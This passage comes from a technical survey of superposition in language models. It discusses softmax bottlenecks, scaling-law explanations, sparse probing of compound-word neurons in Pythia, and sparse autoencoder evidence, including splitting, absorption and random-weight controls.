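apart from a constant, which the softmax ignores. The expression is zero for the two chosen tokens and negative for all others, so making h longer moves all the probability to those two. The same construction with 2k dimensions works for any k tokens, and a small adjustment to h divides the probability among them in any proportions. So if only ten tokens are plausible at each point in a text, twenty dimensions are enough in principle for any vocabulary, but the precision required is again absurd.

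Without such a restriction, a layer whose width is much smaller than the vocabulary can't represent every distribution over tokens. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes this limit, known as the softmax bottleneck. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) states it in terms of a table of log-probabilities with one row per context and one column per token. The table's rank (the number of independent rows) can be at most m + 1. The paper also notes that the bottleneck doesn't restrict which token can rank first.

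### Tokens that can never win

Some arrangements prevent a token from ever having the single highest logit. If one token's vector is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors, its logit is the same weighted average of their logits and can't exceed the largest of them. A token can therefore have the highest logit only if its vector is a corner of the smallest convex shape that contains all the vectors. When the vectors are distinct points on a circle, each one is a corner, and every token can have the highest logit.

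In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) searched 150 public models for tokens that can never be the top prediction. They found none in the seven language models, which included BERT and GPT-2, and some in 13 of the 143 translation models. Almost all of these tokens were noise, such as stray characters, and only two were word stems.

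The search started with h equal to the token's own vector. If another token had the highest logit, the search reflected h to the side where the intended token's logit was higher than the other's. In the language models, this took fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average. But this doesn't show that the models had learned a special arrangement of token vectors, because by the paper's estimate, even 10,000 random vectors would include no unreachable tokens in more than about 30 dimensions.

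Producing every complete ranking of the tokens is much harder for a layer than ranking any given token first. With four tokens in two dimensions, only 12 of the 24 possible rankings can occur. The order of two tokens changes only when h crosses a particular line through the origin, and the six pairs of tokens give six lines, which divide the plane into twelve sectors. For 50,000 tokens in two dimensions, the same argument allows at most about 2.5 billion rankings, a negligible share of the total. So a layer that can rank any token first may still be unable to produce some distributions.

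### Does overlap explain why larger models do better?

A language model's loss (the average penalty for assigning low probability to the actual next token) falls roughly as a power of the model's size. Liu and colleagues proposed that interference between token vectors causes much of this pattern.

They began with the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues, using 10,240 features and widths m from 8 to 1,024. By changing how training penalised the lengths of feature directions, they could make the network drop the rarer features or keep all of them. When it dropped them, the loss depended on how common the missing features were. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, this loss falls as 1/m^(α−1). When the network kept every feature, the loss fell approximately as 1/m for three very different frequency distributions, with fitted exponents of 1.01,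 1.0 and 0.89. This happens because each error comes from an overlap between feature directions, the loss squares the error, and the average squared overlap is about 1/m. When α exceeds about 1.5, however, the exponent for a network that keeps every feature rises to roughly 2(α − 1).

They then fitted the losses of the open language models on four datasets with the formula

L = C/m^a + a constant for each combination of model family and dataset.

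The fit had 18 parameters, 16 of which were constants, and gave a = 0.91 ± 0.04. For the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained to study scaling, the inferred value was 0.88 ± 0.06.

An exponent near 1 counts against the alternative that the model represents only the most common tokens and drops the rest. Token frequencies in text have α close to 1. If a model with 50,000 tokens represented only the m most common, widening it from 768 to 8,192 dimensions would reduce the share of text it missed from about 37% to 16%, a factor of 2.3, whereas a loss proportional to 1/m would fall by a factor of 10.7. But this comparison assumes that the features are tokens. If they are something else with a steeper frequency distribution, such as α = 1.9, dropping the rare ones would also give an exponent of 0.9.

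The fit also can't separate the effect of width from the effects of everything else that grows with it. In these model families, the number of parameters rises approximately as m^2.5, so a model ten times as wide is also about three times as deep. Dividing the width exponent of 0.91 by 2.5 gives 0.36, close to the exponent of 0.35 that other researchers had found for loss against parameters in the Chinchilla models. Liu and colleagues obtained their width exponent for Chinchilla by multiplying that 0.35 by 2.52, so the width exponent is largely the familiar scaling law for parameters, rewritten in terms of width.

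To separate the effects, Liu and Gore (2026), in the follow-up *Neural Scaling Universality*, divide the loss into one term that falls with training time, one proportional to 1/m, one inversely proportional to depth, and a constant. They fixed the exponents in advance and fitted only the sizes of the terms. They concede that the Pythia models cover too small a range to be conclusive about width and depth, but find better support in the Chinchilla data. They attribute about a third of the reducible loss in a compute-optimal model to width.

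The depth term shows why an exponent of 1 is weak evidence for superposition. Liu and Gore attribute this term to layers that make similar corrections with independent errors, which partly cancel when added. This averaging doesn't require features to share dimensions. The 2025 paper cites an earlier model that explains a 1/m loss by the same kind of averaging across width, although that model applies mainly to networks with more parameters than they need.

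The step from overlap to language-model loss has a weakness of its own. Liu and colleagues consider an h of length one that points along the correct token's vector. If all n token vectors have length s and their overlaps average zero, the loss is approximately

(n − 1)e^(−s) × (1 + s²/(2m)).

Only the second term in the brackets depends on width, and the approximation is valid only when s²/m is much less than 1. Under these assumptions, overlap contributes a small part of an already small loss. Longer vectors would remove nearly all of that loss. Liu and colleagues reply that s can't grow freely, because the model also has to represent real uncertainty about the next token. This plausibly explains the shape of the curve, but they don't check whether the overlap term is large enough to account for the measured losses.

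There is some direct evidence that the output layer isn't what limits models. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) compared a model's predictions with the actual frequencies of next tokens in its training data. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters and a width of 2,560, it also computed the best approximation that any output layer of that width could produce. This approximation was closer to the actual frequencies than the trained model's predictions were. The paper leaves open whether this would hold for a larger sample, which matters because an output layer of that width can match the frequencies for up to 2,560 contexts as closely as one likes.

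The output layer could still slow learning. During training, the error signal has one value for each token in the vocabulary, and the layer compresses it to m values before passing it back. *Lost in Backpropagation* calls this a gradient bottleneck. If it causes part of the loss, width would matter at the output for a reason other than interference between features. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) also links superposition to the speed of learning, but it uses a toy model and studies training time instead of width.

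### Why the result stops at the output layer

| Test | Word vectors | Output layers |
|---|---|---|
| Independent feature list | partly: WordNet lists senses, but the atoms come from the vectors | partly: the vocabulary is a fixed list, but only one token comes next |
| Overlap | pass for the atoms, which outnumber the dimensions | pass, but certain in advance |
| Joint recovery | partly: 65% of choices correct in the lineup, with extra information | not shown: one token at a time can win |
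| Count above width | pass only if the atoms are features | pass only if tokens are features and winning is enough |
| Predicted dependence on sparsity and width | not tested | partly: overlap shrinks with width, as it does for random vectors |
| Use by the network | not tested | pass, but easily: the logits are the network's output |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the measurements support one interpretation of the output layer but don't identify what causes loss to scale in the rest of the network. The result doesn't carry over to middle layers for two reasons.

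One reason is that the output vectors are directions for reading h, one for each word in the vocabulary. They don't show which features the network added together to produce h. In the example with sixteen neurons, the 65,536 reading directions overlap, but the features they read are orthogonal. The other reason is that features in a middle layer can be active together. A layer may have to represent a sentence's language, topic, grammar and tone at once, and an error in any of these can affect later computation. Placing each feature on a circle and reading off the largest would recover only one of them.

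Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, tried to measure overlap across a whole network instead. Their measure combines how strongly a model's output responds to small changes in its input with how much the responses to different changes overlap. In 152 small language models of different depths and widths, models with a lower value generally had a lower loss. Among models with the same number of parameters, the correlation between this value and loss was at least 0.95 at 10 million parameters and above, but close to zero or negative at 1 and 1.6 million. However, the measure is not a count of features, because it doesn't separate the strength of the responses from their overlap, and the paper shows that noise can produce the same relation in ordinary linear regression.

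Sun and colleagues' models read text as bytes, so their vocabulary has only 256 entries. Models like these would allow a cleaner test of the scaling argument. Once the width reaches 256, every token can have its own orthogonal direction. If the loss continued to fall as 1/m beyond that point, with depth and training held fixed, interference between tokens could not be the cause. If superposition were responsible, it would have to involve features inside the network, and researchers would again need a list of those features.

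## Compound words in the early layers of Pythia

Researchers can write a partial list of a language model's features by hand, since no ready-made list exists, and search for the neurons that carry each feature. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) did this for more than 100 properties of text. In early layers, they found neurons that each respond to many unrelated phrases but can together identify a single one. They believed this was the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model.

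### Probes limited to a few neurons

An ordinary linear probe can draw on every neuron in a layer, so its success doesn't show which neurons carry the property. A sparse probe can use at most k of them. Setting k = 1 identifies the most informative neuron, and raising k shows how much other neurons add. Checking every set is usually impractical, because a layer of 8,192 neurons contains about 92 billion sets of three. Gurnee and colleagues compared several shortcuts. The simplest ranks neurons by how much their average activation differs between inputs with and without the property, and it performed almost as well as far slower methods.

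They probed the MLP neurons of seven Pythia models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, for properties in ten categories, including parts of speech, programming languages and facts about people. They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases that the probe finds) and is 1 for a perfect classifier. On average, the best single neuron scored about 0.83 and the best eight about 0.90. One randomly chosen neuron scored 0.57 and eight scored 0.76, so one well-chosen neuron predicted a property better than eight random ones.

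As another control, the group tested whether the neuron axes matter for compound words by comparing the 50 best neurons in a layer with the 50 best of a set of random directions. The neurons did better. This is evidence against a code that spreads every feature over the whole layer, but not against one that mixes features within small groups of neurons.

### Three neurons for "social security"

Pythia processes "social security" as two tokens, although the phrase means something that neither word means alone. In other work from 2022, Elhage and colleagues suggested that early layers "detokenise" text by combining tokens into more useful units. Common phrases may far outnumber the neurons, so Gurnee and colleagues considered these phrases a natural candidate for superposition.

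They took the thousand most common word pairs in a large collection of text and dropped those in which one word made the other easy to guess. From the rest, they chose 21 whose meaning differs from that of the separate words, such as "prime factors" and "living room". For each pair, the probe had to separate 2,000 snippets ending in the pair from 8,000 near misses. For "social security", half the near misses kept only the first word, as in "social media", and half kept only the second, as in "national security".

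For each compound, many single neurons passed this test almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text the same neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model fired on both "prime factors" and "International Coven" (presumably the start of "International Covenant"). When the group searched 10 billion tokens for the inputs that activated that neuron most, 16 of the top 20 were German words beginning with "Schönhe".

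These other responses were hard to see in the probe's data because a fifth of the examples contained the target. Suppose a neuron fires on 99% of the occurrences of "prime factors" and on 1% of everything else. Its F1 on such data would be about 0.98. But if the phrase occurs once in 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, only about one in 1,000 of the neuron's activations there would be for "prime factors".

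Several neurons can together identify a compound word that none of them identifies reliably alone. For "social security", the group showed three neurons from one layer that each fired on the phrase and mostly stayed inactive on the near misses. Each also fired on other phrases, sometimes more strongly. But those other phrases were different for each neuron, so the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination the group observed.

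Phrases suit this arrangement because only one two-word phrase can end at any given token. Suppose each neuron is either on (1) or off (0), and each phrase turns on a different set of three neurons. The activations in a phrase's set then add up to 3 when that phrase is present and at most 2 when another phrase is, so a threshold of 2.5 can tell the phrases apart.

### Unions and combinations

A sparse probe can succeed on a union of narrower properties, as the probe for "red" does in Thorpe's local code. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for particular sports, and a probe for "athlete" could add these up. In a union, different neurons fire on different occasions, one for a footballer and another for a baseball player. The three "social security" neurons all fire on the same phrase, which is evidence against a union.

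The three neurons mostly stay inactive on near misses such as "social media". This rules out another simple explanation, in which one neuron detects "social" and another detects "security". The sum of those two would also be highest for "social security", but the first neuron would activate as strongly on "social media" as on the full phrase.

Neither argument rules out that the layer represents a compound word by combining finer features. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a living female footballer, whom a probe could identify from three neurons, one each for "living", "female" and "plays football". In the same way, "social security" might activate separate neurons for welfare payments, retirement and identity numbers. Each would also fire on other phrases, such as "unemployment benefit", "pension fund" or "passport number". The three features could have orthogonal directions, and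 the layer would not need a separate feature for the phrase.

| What the neurons represent | "social security" | "social media" | "national security" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | both neurons fire | the "social" neuron fires | the "security" neuron fires |
| Many phrases each, in superposition | all three fire | mostly none | mostly none |
| One finer feature each | all three fire | mostly none | mostly none |

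The neurons' other responses are evidence for superposition, because it is hard to name a property that "prime factors" shares with "International Coven", though one could exist. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites Cammarata's proposal that much apparent polysemanticity comes from generalising across related patterns.

Shared words can create one such hidden relation. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* found that, in nine models, including three Pythia models, neurons' responses overlapped more for one word used with two different meanings than for two words with the same meaning. This effect can't explain the pair of phrases here, because they have no word in common.

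The experiment also tested only meaningful compounds, 21 in all, with no arbitrary pairs such as "purple factors" for comparison. That comparison matters because Hänni and colleagues' proof about random networks suggests that a layer can make many word pairs readable without having learned them as phrases.

### A neuron for French

In the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that each fired almost exclusively in one context, such as French text, American patent documents or code in the programming language Go. They suggested that such contexts get their own neurons because they affect the prediction of most tokens in a passage, which makes interference harmful. A model also has to infer a context from many small clues, so it is less clearly present or absent than a phrase.

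To see whether the models used these neurons, the group ablated them one at a time, setting the neuron's activation to zero throughout the text. In the 70-million-parameter model, ablating a French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% and barely affected other contexts. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, ablating one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%.

The first result shows that the small model relied on its French neuron. The second doesn't show that the large model had a weaker representation of French or packed it more tightly. The large model has about 43 times as many neurons (524,288 against 12,288), and the effect was 40 times smaller, so each neuron's influence may have been diluted, though two models are too few to establish such a trend. The large model may also have had several French neurons that could replace one another, or separate neurons for narrower properties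 such as French verbs. Ablating groups of these neurons would help distinguish these cases.

Ablation also cannot show that a neuron represents only French. The French neuron fired on French names in other text too, and it might represent a rare second feature that never appeared in the test data.

*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) examines a neuron that detects German text in the same small model. Fixing its activation at its average on English text raised the loss on German by more than 10%. At some point in training, 229 neurons detected German with an F1 of at least 0.85, but ablating most of them had no noticeable effect. The first neuron also became a good detector well before the model depended on it.

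Quirke and colleagues also found later neurons that continue common German phrases only when the German neuron is active. They speculated that this reduces interference from superposition, because text in other languages might otherwise partly activate the phrase neurons.

### Later evidence about early layers

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for signs of superposition in the weights. If a layer packs mutually exclusive features around a circle and a ReLU recovers them, the directions must get longer and the biases more negative as features are added. The five features in the pentagon need a bias of −0.45, while a hundred features need a bias of about −506 and directions of length 22.5. In Pythia, the combination of large input weights and negative biases was most pronounced in the first quarter of the layers.

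The group acknowledged that something else might explain the pattern. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, large weights and negative biases in the 1–5% of neurons that recur across models trained from different random starts. Those neurons usually have a clear interpretation, so the pattern isn't specific to superposition.

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about early layers. In the OPT models, many early neurons fired only on one to five particular tokens. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of neurons never fired across more than 20 million tokens of text. They suggested that early layers have relatively few concepts per neuron. A layer with so many unused neurons does not seem short of neurons. Both studies may be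 right about their own models, which differ in size and activation function.

Later work has supported the idea that early layers assemble tokens into words. In Llama2-7B, *From Tokens to Words* (2024) found extra attention to a word's earlier tokens in layers 1 and 2, but not in later layers. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) describes a similar process in twelve models, in which attention brings in a signal from the preceding pieces and the MLP combines it with the current piece. But it tested only words that have a token of their own and were split artificially, so it leaves open how models handle rare words and names that always take several tokens, which are the most likely to need superposition.

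Individual neurons have also proved more useful than superposition might suggest. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as the directions that sparse autoencoders learn. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects. These results are compatible with superposition if the same neurons also contribute to other tasks.

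### Twenty-one compounds and 8,192 neurons

Gurnee and colleagues showed examples for all 21 compounds in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. Each layer of that model has 8,192 neurons, so the number of compounds is about 0.26% of the number of neurons in a layer. In an appendix, the group say that superposition "requires identifying more features than neurons to conclusively show", which their experiment did not do.

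They argued for the larger count indirectly. GPT-3 has about 5 million neurons and probably stores information about more people than that. If every person had a direction in some layer, at least one layer would hold more features than neurons. But a model can distinguish people without giving each one a direction, just as Thorpe's semi-local code distinguishes sixteen objects with eight features.

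Polysemantic neurons don't show whether features outnumber neurons either. Suppose a layer has m neurons and d features, each neuron responds to r features on average, and each feature activates s neurons on average. The number of neuron–feature pairs is then both mr and ds, so d = mr/s, and features outnumber neurons only if r is greater than s. For phrases, r is clearly large, but s may be too, because even the fiftieth-best neuron for a compound had a high F1.

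| Test | Result for compound words | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Independent feature list | partly | The list came from text rather than neurons, but only one pair can end at each token |
| Overlap | likely, but not measured | Neurons respond to many phrases, but nobody estimated the phrases' directions |
| Joint recovery | not tested | Each compound had its own probe and dataset |
| Count above width | not tested | There were 21 compounds and 8,192 neurons |
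| Predicted dependence on sparsity and width | not shown | The number of neurons needed to detect a compound changed little with model size |
| Use by the network | not tested | The reported ablations concern other neurons |

The result on width is ambiguous. The layers widen from 2,048 neurons in the smallest model to 16,384 in the largest, which should reduce how much features share neurons if the set of features stays the same. But a larger model may also learn more phrases and use the extra neurons for them.

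Like the one outlined for brain recordings, a stronger experiment would use one decoder to read more than 8,192 phrases from a single layer, with arbitrary word pairs as a control. It would also need to include features that can occur at the same token as a phrase, such as language, topic and capitalisation. Otherwise the experiment could succeed simply because phrases never occur together, as with the tokens on a circle.

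## Sparse dictionaries trained on language models

A sparse autoencoder learns directions from a layer's activations, without a predefined list of features, so that each activation vector can be rebuilt from only a few of them. Researchers then work out what each direction might mean. The best-known evidence for superposition in language models comes from this method, which found millions of directions in a middle layer of a commercial model.

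### How a sparse autoencoder works

The autoencoder turns an activation vector h, with m entries, into n numbers called latents:

zᵢ = ReLU(uᵢ·h + bᵢ)

It then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of n directions plus a constant vector c:

ĥ = c + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z_n v_n

Training adjusts all the vectors and biases to minimise the average of

|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ zᵢ|vᵢ|.

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises active latents, so most latents are zero on most inputs. Without the factor |vᵢ|, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking a latent and lengthening its direction to compensate. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents on each input.

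Engineers call the first step the encoder and the second the decoder, but the first step acts as a decoder in the sense used so far. The directions vᵢ are candidate feature directions.

If a layer adds up many sparse features, a large enough dictionary might find them. But training doesn't reveal how many features there are, because researchers choose the number of latents, n, in advance. *Scaling Monosemanticity* trained dictionaries with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. In these dictionaries, 2%, 35% and 65% of the latents respectively were "dead", meaning that they never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. That leaves about 1, 2.7 and 12 million live latents. The live count kept rising with the chosen size, so none of the three is an estimate of how many features the model has. Shi and colleagues report that the developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for Google's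 Gemma models, also say that 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features.

Shi and colleagues also describe a method that splits a network's weights into parts. In a small language model, the number of parts in use stayed at roughly 6,500 to 7,000 even though the number available varied eightfold. Parts of the weights aren't features of a layer, but if a method discovers the number of features in a layer, that number should be similarly stable.

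### From a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a one-layer transformer in 2023. According to the 2024 follow-up, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, they found latents for Arabic script and DNA sequences, most of which matched no single neuron. The follow-up studied the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

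To test what the latents mean, the team asked Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, to rate from 0 to 3 how well the text that activated a latent matched its proposed description. For four latents with simple descriptions, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, strong activations almost always matched and weak ones matched less well. Claude 3 Opus also predicted activations from written explanations much better for 100 random latents than for 100 random neurons. Of the latents checked, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer, so most weren't copies of neurons.

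In steering experiments, the team fixed the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its maximum value, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Another latent fired on bugs in Python, C and Scheme but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Raising it made the model invent an error message for correct code. Lowering it on faulty code made the model give the output the code would have produced without the bug. A third latent fired on functions that add. Raising it made the model treat a function that multiplies 1 by 2 as one that adds them, and answer 3.

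This is good evidence that many of the directions are meaningful and that the model uses them. But orthogonal features that lie off the neuron axes could give the same results, so the argument for superposition depends on the number of latents. Anthropic has not published the model's width, but no transformer layer is anywhere near 12 million dimensions wide.

Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. A concept had an even chance of getting its own latent when its frequency in the training text was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs about a billion live latents. The model could name all of London's boroughs, but even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. The team infers that the model has many more features than they found. However, the same pattern would appear if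 a dictionary used each extra latent for the next most frequent combination of features from a smaller set. The paper notes that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City.

### Sixteen latents for eight neurons

A dictionary can have more latents than the layer has neurons even when the layer has no superposition. Thorpe's semi-local code, which has four colour neurons and four shape neurons, is an example. Suppose each input shows one object. A dictionary with eight latents, one per neuron, reconstructs every object exactly using two active latents. A dictionary with sixteen latents, one per combination of colour and shape, also reconstructs every object exactly, using one active latent. The latent for red circles computes ReLU(red + circle − 1), which is 1 for a red circle and 0 for anything else, and its direction has a 1 on both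 the red and circle neurons.

The sparsity penalty per object is 2λ for the eight-latent dictionary and √2λ, or about 1.41λ, for the sixteen-latent dictionary, where one latent is active and its direction has length √2. Training therefore favours sixteen latents in eight dimensions. Each has a clear meaning, many of their directions overlap, and adding the red-circle direction to the activations would make later layers respond as if a red circle were present.

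Something similar may happen in language models. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Leask and colleagues, who trained a second dictionary on the 49,152 directions of a dictionary for GPT-2. The second dictionary had 2,304 latents, about four of them active per direction, and explained 55% of the directions' variance. Many of the original latents may therefore be combinations of a smaller set. That set is still three times GPT-2's width, but its size, like the original dictionary's, was a choice.

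### Splitting

A latent in a small dictionary often corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. The "San Francisco" latent in Claude's smallest dictionary became two latents in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Larger dictionaries also contain some latents with no counterpart in smaller ones, such as a group about earthquakes.

Makelov and colleagues found that splitting can occur even when there are no finer features to reveal. Shi and colleagues report an experiment with points in 100 dimensions drawn from two round clouds. The natural description has two features, one per cloud. Yet a randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower training loss than the best possible dictionary with two, for every penalty weight tested up to about 7. Two latents can indicate which cloud a point belongs to but not where it lies within the cloud, and the additional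 latents capture part of that scatter. Even if each coordinate of the scatter counts as a feature, there are only 100 coordinates, a tenth of the number of latents.

The same group found splitting in GPT-2, where a binary property, the position of a name in a sentence, was spread over at least ten latents. Most of these latents fired on separate small sets of prompts with no obvious theme.

### Absorption

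A latent can also fail to fire on some of the inputs it seems to describe. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption. Shi and colleagues give a version of the argument with orthogonal features.

Suppose two features have perpendicular directions w₁ and w₂ of length one, and the second occurs only when the first does. For example, the token "short" always starts with S. The activations are then 0, w₁ or w₁ + w₂. A dictionary with the directions w₁ and w₂ has both latents active on w₁ + w₂, for a penalty of 2λ. Another dictionary has the directions w₁ and w₁ + w₂, and its first latent is off whenever the second feature is present. It reconstructs the activations equally well, but its penalty on w₁ + w₂ is only √2λ.

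The second dictionary's directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71 even though the features don't overlap, so overlapping latents are not evidence of overlapping features.

Chanin and colleagues found a case like this in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. One latent detected words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but did not fire on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead. Setting the "short" latent to zero lowered the model's score for the correct first letter by more than 6 logits relative to other letters, while no other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. Removing the "starts with S" direction from the "short" latent eliminated the effect, so the "short" latent carried the information about the first letter. This example covers only one latent in one dictionary, but in a wider survey of first-letter latents, absorption rates reached about 35% and rose with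 dictionary size.

### Dictionaries for random networks

Interpretable latents are not reliable evidence of what a network has learned, because they also appear in networks with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained dictionaries on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. They had a language model explain each latent, then scored each explanation by how well it identified the tokens on which the latent fired. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. As a check, they also gave every occurrence of a token a fresh random vector, and the scores fell almost to chance.

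The random networks do better than this check because they still give each token a consistent vector. Tokens are sparse and easy to interpret, so a dictionary can find them in a network that has never been trained. Tokens also outnumber the dimensions, as in an output layer, so a dictionary can have more interpretable latents than the network has dimensions, even if the network has learned no features.

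Latents in networks with random weights tended to fire on one token or a few, however deep the layer, while those in trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Claude's latent for bugs in three programming languages would be hard to explain in terms of single tokens. The gap in scores between trained and random networks was also larger in small models, and Bricken and colleagues had found clearly different scores for trained and random one-layer transformers.

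### Dictionaries with random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and restricted the dictionary instead. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B, using 73,728 latents for a layer of width 2,304. In one version, the directions vᵢ stayed fixed at random values while the rest of the autoencoder learned as usual. In another, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

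The partly frozen dictionaries scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones and 0.5 for guessing. They also did about as well as the fully trained ones when the group edited latents to change one fact about a city without changing others. These results, like the random directions in BERT that seemed meaningful to annotators, show that a good interpretability score is weak evidence that a direction is a feature of the network.

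However, partial freezing still allows a good deal of learning. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that point, whereas two random directions in this layer typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Completely frozen directions are a stricter control. They matched trained ones in a test of whether a single latent could identify a named concept, scoring 0.70 with 225 latents active, but did worse at editing facts (0.57 to 0.62, against 0.72 to 0.74) and at rebuilding activations. With 160 latents active, a dictionary explained 58% of the variance with frozen directions, 79% with partly frozen directions, and 85% with fully trained ones.

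Korznikov and colleagues also tested dictionaries on artificial activations with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, made about 20 features active on each input, and gave each dictionary the same number of latents as there were directions. When all the features were equally common, one popular type of dictionary explained 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent.

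In so few dimensions, even random directions can explain two thirds of the variance. If we pick the 20 out of 3,200 random directions that have the largest dot products with any given activation vector and fit the best weights, they explain about 68% of the vector's squared length on average.

The failure depended on the type of dictionary. The one that recovered 3 directions fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs. A second type, which fixes the number for each input, recovered 99.9% of the directions from the same data. When some features were much more common than others, as is likely in real text, the second type recovered 43%. Three other types recovered 7–9%, and almost all of the directions they found were for the most common features.

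This experiment may also pack features more tightly than a real layer does. The formula k log(d/k), doubled to match the simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, gives about 200 dimensions for reading 20 active features out of 3,200, twice as many as the data had. If Gemma's 73,728 latents were all features, with 160 active at once, they would need about 2,000 dimensions, and the layer has 2,304. The failures show that a dictionary's latents can't be taken as a list of features just because they rebuild the activations well. They aren't evidence against superposition, since the artificial data had 32 features per dimension by design.

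### Evidence that the directions are not arbitrary

Real activations are easier to reconstruct than noise. In the same calculation for Gemma's layer, 160 directions chosen from 73,728 random ones explain about 43% of the variance of unstructured noise. Fully trained dictionaries explained 85% of the variance of the real activations.

Gao and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues summarise, measured how quickly the error falls as the dictionary size n grows. The reducible error, which is the part above a constant floor, fell as n^−0.26 for GPT-2 activations and as n^−0.04 for Gaussian data with the same number of dimensions. Doubling the dictionary therefore removed about 16% of the reducible error for GPT-2 and about 3% for the Gaussian data.

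These comparisons show that the activations have structure that a wide dictionary can find, but that structure need not be a large number of sparse features. Clusters of similar inputs, combinations of a few features and curved features can all make extra latents useful. Correlations between neurons also make activations easier to reconstruct than unstructured noise, so Gaussian data with the same correlations would be a fairer control.

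Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, tested sparsity more directly. Their basic measure divides the sum of the feature values on an input by the largest value. If three features are equally active and the rest are zero, the result is 3. Their preferred version adds a penalty for the part of the input that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. On artificial data, this version distinguished sparse sums of features from three kinds of data without that structure. By their measurements, the token embeddings of BERT, GPT-2 and several smaller models were much sparser than Gaussian data, and every layer of four small BERT models was also sparse.

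Superposition relies on sparsity, so a non-sparse result would have been evidence against it. But a layer with 500 rare features on 500 perpendicular directions would also score as sparse, and the measure doesn't count features. Deng and colleagues also warn that the measure may stop working if features greatly outnumber dimensions, because the sum of the features then starts to look Gaussian. A layer with very heavy superposition might therefore fail the test.

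The strongest evidence that the learned directions matter comes from a task that researchers already understood in detail. Given a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", GPT-2 should continue with "Mary". Makelov and colleagues knew which properties the model uses, such as the names and their order, and tested whether changing a few latents could have the same effect as swapping in activations from a different sentence. According to Shi and colleagues, dictionaries with frozen random directions did markedly worse than trained ones. Dictionaries trained on text from this task came close to one the researchers built by hand from the known properties. Dictionaries trained on general text did worse on every test, perhaps partly because they were tuned less.

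Training finds directions that the network uses, and random directions are not an adequate substitute. This supports the sixth test, use by the network. It doesn't help show that the layer represents more properties than it has dimensions, because the task involves only a handful of properties and the layer has 768 dimensions.

### Chess and Othello

Board games let researchers write a list of features without looking at the network. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studied two small transformers, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random games of Othello. The models receive only lists of moves, yet the chess model plays a legal move 99.8% of the time, so it presumably tracks the board.

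The main list contains every combination of a piece and a square, such as "white knight on f3". Karvonen and colleagues used it to score dictionaries in two ways. For coverage, they found the latent that best detected each property and averaged the F1 scores of these latents. For board reconstruction, they used every latent that was right about a property at least 95% of the time, and predicted the property whenever any of them fired.

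| | Chess: coverage | Chess: board reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Dictionary, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes, trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Here the untrained model scores far below the trained one, unlike in the experiments of Heap and colleagues, because the lists of moves don't state where the pieces are. The dictionaries found something the networks had learned. But a single latent rarely corresponds to a single property, even though the probes show the information is there. The higher scores for board reconstruction suggest that many latents detect a property only in certain positions, so several have to be combined.

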